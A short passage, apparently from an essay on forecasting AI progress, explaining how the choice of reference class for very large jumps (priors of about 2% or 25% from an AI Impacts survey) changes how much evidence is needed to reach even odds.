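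The amount of evidence needed to justify an exception also depends on the reference class. The two ways of counting very large jumps in the AI Impacts survey, by years and by data points, gave priors of about 2% and 25%. To reach even odds from a prior of 25%, the evidence must be three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with 49 times as likely from a prior of 2%. Two forecasters who agree on the strength of the new evidence can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they start from different reference classes.
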